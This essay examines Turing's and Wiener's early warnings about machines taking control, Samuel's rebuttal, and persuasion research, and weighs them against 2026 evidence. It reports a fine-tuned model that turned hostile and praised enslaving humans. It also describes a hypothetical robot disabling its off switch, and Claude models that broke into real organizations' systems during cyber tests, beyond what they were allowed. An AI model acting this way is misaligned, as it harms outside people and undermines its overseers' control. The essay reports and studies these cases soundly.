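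In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws, in which the assistant didn't warn the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

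No one had given this model hostility to humans as a purpose, and rereading the instructions would not have revealed it. To be "quite sure" of a trained model's purpose, people have to test how it behaves, and the tests may miss something. Wiener came close to describing this difficulty elsewhere in the article, when he wrote that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of a machine's "real tactical intentions".

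Turing's schoolmaster, with his keys for pleasure and pain, resembles modern training more than anything in Wiener's sentence does. But Turing had already written in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed the Turing test, that a teacher who can only reward and punish cannot convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He wanted the teacher to use language as well. Today's developers can do that, and their models usually understand the unstated conditions that the magic in "The Monkey's Paw" ignored, but a model can understand what people want without being disposed to do it.

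### How the quotations drift

Writers who repeat Turing's line often get its source wrong. The columnist John Naughton places it in the 1950 paper, which doesn't contain it. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), combines the two 1951 talks into a neat argument that Turing never gave in that form. He also ties the talks to the 1950 paper, which he introduces before writing that Turing made his remarks "at the time".

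In the 2022 essay, Russell mistakenly says that Turing was lecturing to "a learned society in Manchester". The '51 Society was a radio programme, but its name suggests a learned society, and the title of the typescript Russell cites describes the talk as a lecture given to the society.

These errors all make the line sound more scholarly than it was, because a forecast in a philosophy journal or before a learned society seems more considered than the closing remark of a radio talk. But Ball does keep something that Russell's quotation loses. He mentions Turing's debt to *Erewhon*, and when he calls the prediction a fear, he adds "if indeed fear it was".

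## Does the age of a warning make it more credible?

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as his main example, thought Wiener had misunderstood what such machines can do. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. If a founder's warning counts as evidence, Samuel's reply does too, because he was himself a founder of AI and knew the program better than Wiener did.

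### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

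Samuel gave a fuller version to the *Fortune* journalist Burck for *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964). By then his program consistently beat him, but he attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed. He accepted that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines. But he argued that people would first have to show them how, which would require people themselves to understand even more. He concluded that people would necessarily stay on top.

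Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, Wiener's main argument holds, because a goal can come entirely from the programmer and still lead to results the programmer doesn't want. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory asked for maximum output, and that request led to bottles he couldn't sell.

Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" even helps explain how the harm arises. When Russell's coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch, it acts on a subsidiary intention that nobody asked for but that follows from the goal of fetching coffee. AI safety researchers now use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of intelligent agents to adopt certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is.

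Samuel's point is stronger against Turing's line about machines taking control and Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves, since neither explains why a machine would want control. But some of Samuel's colleagues would not have been troubled by the choice he offered between magic and mechanical people. Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other AI pioneers, thought a person was no more or less determinate than a computer.

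The weakest part of Samuel's case is his belief that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. The one apparent exception he admitted to Burck was a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells are connected. The neural networks behind today's AI are far from copies of the brain, but training sets the strength of their connections, so developers can build very capable ones without understanding how they work.

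### Wiener as a failed prophet

By 1981 Samuel thought events had proved him right. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, Samuel (1981) said that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener died too soon to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would do a great deal of good.

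The same comment gives a reason to distrust early judgments. In 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he believed they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel called this complacency and said Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. But Samuel made his own judgment when computers were still far less capable than today's, and Wiener had expected the danger to grow as they improved.

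Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, uses the same history to mock present-day warnings. It presents Wiener as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent people who warn about AI. It concludes that Wiener's prophecies, like Samuel Butler's before them, did not come true, "but this time - like last time - it is different".

Age counts against one of Wiener's predictions. In 1949 he drafted an article for *The New York Times*, which never ran it, predicting mass unemployment and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" as machines replaced factory workers. No such collapse came in the decades that followed. But the draft also said that machines would do whatever we request, "not what we ought to ask them to do". Because this describes a kind of mistake, it isn't refuted just because decades have passed.

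Neither man set a near date for machines taking control. Turing's outer limit was a thousand years. Wiener would not even predict when a machine would play chess at master level, although friends working on the problem expected it in 10 to 25 years.

The decades without a machine takeover therefore do little to refute the warnings. Suppose someone in 1951 thought there was a 50% chance that machines would take control within a thousand years, with every year equally likely. After 75 years without a takeover, that person should still put the chance at about 48%. If they had instead spread the same 50% over one hundred years, their estimate should have dropped to 20%.

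A warning without a date is also hard to confirm. Turing and Wiener took little risk of being proved wrong, so they deserve less credit if events start to match their warnings. Simon took a much greater risk in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by the prediction in 1964. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

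### How much a founder's warning should count

Quoting founders is a good way to answer the claim that only outsiders are worried about AI. Russell named Turing and Wiener for this purpose when he replied to Etzioni, and one or two such names are enough to rebut the claim.

The early warnings don't show that the worry is correct, because the field's founders disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Marvin Minsky told audiences to expect an era that might well be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines", and he predicted that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Wiener was much calmer in 1952 than in 1960, so a speaker could quote him on either side. Neither he nor Turing lived to see a modern AI system.

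How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how often founders would give it even if there were no danger. In an invented example, a listener starts with a 10% belief in the danger, and founders would warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and founders warn in 80 of those. They also warn in 540 of the 900 harmless cases. The danger is therefore real in 80 of the 620 cases with a warning, so a warning should raise the listener's belief only to about 13%.

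If founders warned in 10% of harmless cases, there would be 90 false warnings instead of 540. The danger would then be real in 80 of the 170 cases with a warning, so belief in it should rise to about 47%.

The table extends the example to a second founder, assuming that each makes up his mind independently.

| What the listener hears | Belief if founders warn in 60% of harmless cases | Belief if founders warn in 10% of harmless cases |
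|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| One founder warns | 13% | 47% |
| Two founders warn | 16% | 88% |
| One founder warns and another does not | 7% | 16% |

As the last row shows, a speaker who quotes Wiener but leaves out Samuel's disagreement can make the case look much stronger than it is. The third row overstates what a second warning adds here, because Turing and Wiener both took the idea from Butler rather than reaching it independently.

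The long history of such fears suggests that the 60% figure is closer to the truth. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve back to the 1860s, within a few years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler published his first version in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, nine years before *Erewhon*. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. At that stage he expected the machines to treat us kindly, since they would still need us to feed and repair them.

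Others soon took up the theme. In about 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall described a mechanical device that could learn from feedback and might build others like itself, which would then evolve by natural selection. George Eliot wrote about self-reproducing machines in 1879, and her narrator says these ideas seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Robots rise up against their makers in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in an American pulp magazine in 1929, machines take over as the next stage of evolution.

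All these writers imagined such machines long before anyone could build a computer, so people evidently give this warning even when there is little sign of danger. Taylor and Dorin observe that people in present debates rarely look back further than the 1940s and 1950s. A speaker who wants to show that the worry is old could start in 1863, but the earlier date would make it look less like an expert finding.

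Most of these authors were novelists, and founders of computing may be harder to alarm. That argument is stronger for Wiener than for Turing. Turing gave little argument that cleverer machines would take control, and he ended by citing Butler, possibly half in jest. Wiener had new evidence, a program that had learned to beat its programmer, and he explained what he thought followed from it. But a listener who can check his reasoning needs to rely less on his reputation.

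### Which messages persuade people?

An old warning may persuade an audience even if it is weak evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested an opening with Turing and Wiener. The closest experiments used Russell's 2014 essay on myths and moonshine, which he wrote before he started quoting the two warnings.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. The survey randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read: an excerpt from Russell's essay, a warning by Bill Joy, a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no text changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued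 past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

The answers Field collected before the reading may be more useful to a speaker. About 77% of the experts already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so such an audience has little need to hear that respectable people worry. But 35% also agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, a belief Wiener argues against in his article.

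An earlier pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. Russell's essay ranked in the middle. The researchers preferred technical pieces written by people in their own field, and some complained about philosophical approaches, an emphasis on fears and a lack of empirical evidence. A quotation from 1951 would do little to address those complaints.

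A long conversation may do more to change people's minds. In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% of the researchers said, five to six months after an interview about AI risk, that it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, and there is no way to tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

Results for the public are mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group, which suggests that opening with a warning about losing control to machines may work poorly. But the study tested what moves people to act, and a message can change someone's beliefs without moving them to act.

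The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these risks, measured people's concern on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a news item. In *AI X-risk in the News*, an item from *The Economist* raised the median by more than 2.5 points, and the group suggested that trusted outlets may persuade people more. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing an effect of authority, but the items also differed in content, so trust may not explain the difference.

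People who go to a talk on AI risk may need little persuading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% after the event. The audience had chosen to attend. The event also combined a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions, so the survey can't show which part persuaded people.

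This would not be hard to test directly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people for their views, gave them different versions of a briefing packet and then asked again. Researchers could do the same with one argument for AI risk, giving some people a version with Turing's and Wiener's words and names, some a version with the words but not the names, and some a version with neither.

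### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Turing expected machine thinking to "outstrip our feeble powers", and this is now happening in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results also count against Samuel's claim that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, because no mathematician knew how to solve the problems.

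They support only the first half of Turing's prediction. A system can prove theorems that people can't and still work on the problems people choose, for as long as people choose.

The evidence for Wiener's point is more direct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models kept trying to solve the exercise and showed no sign of goals beyond it. Anthropic found them reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

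This is close to what Wiener described. The testers wanted the hidden data, but they also wanted outsiders left alone, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. His point about timing fits too. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered what had happened only when it searched its records later. In August, it found an incident that had happened in January 2026.

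Other details fit Wiener less well. The magic in his stories takes requests literally, whereas Anthropic found that its models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped when it realized they were real, although reruns suggested that it might easily have carried on. Simple isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the most serious case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

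The problem also occurred outside the faulty set-up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own cybersecurity test on one of the same models and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

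These incidents would be just as worrying if Wiener had never given his warning. But they make his reasoning look better than it did to Samuel in 1981, because the models did harm while pursuing a task people had given them. Wiener had seen how that could happen when his best example was a program that played checkers.
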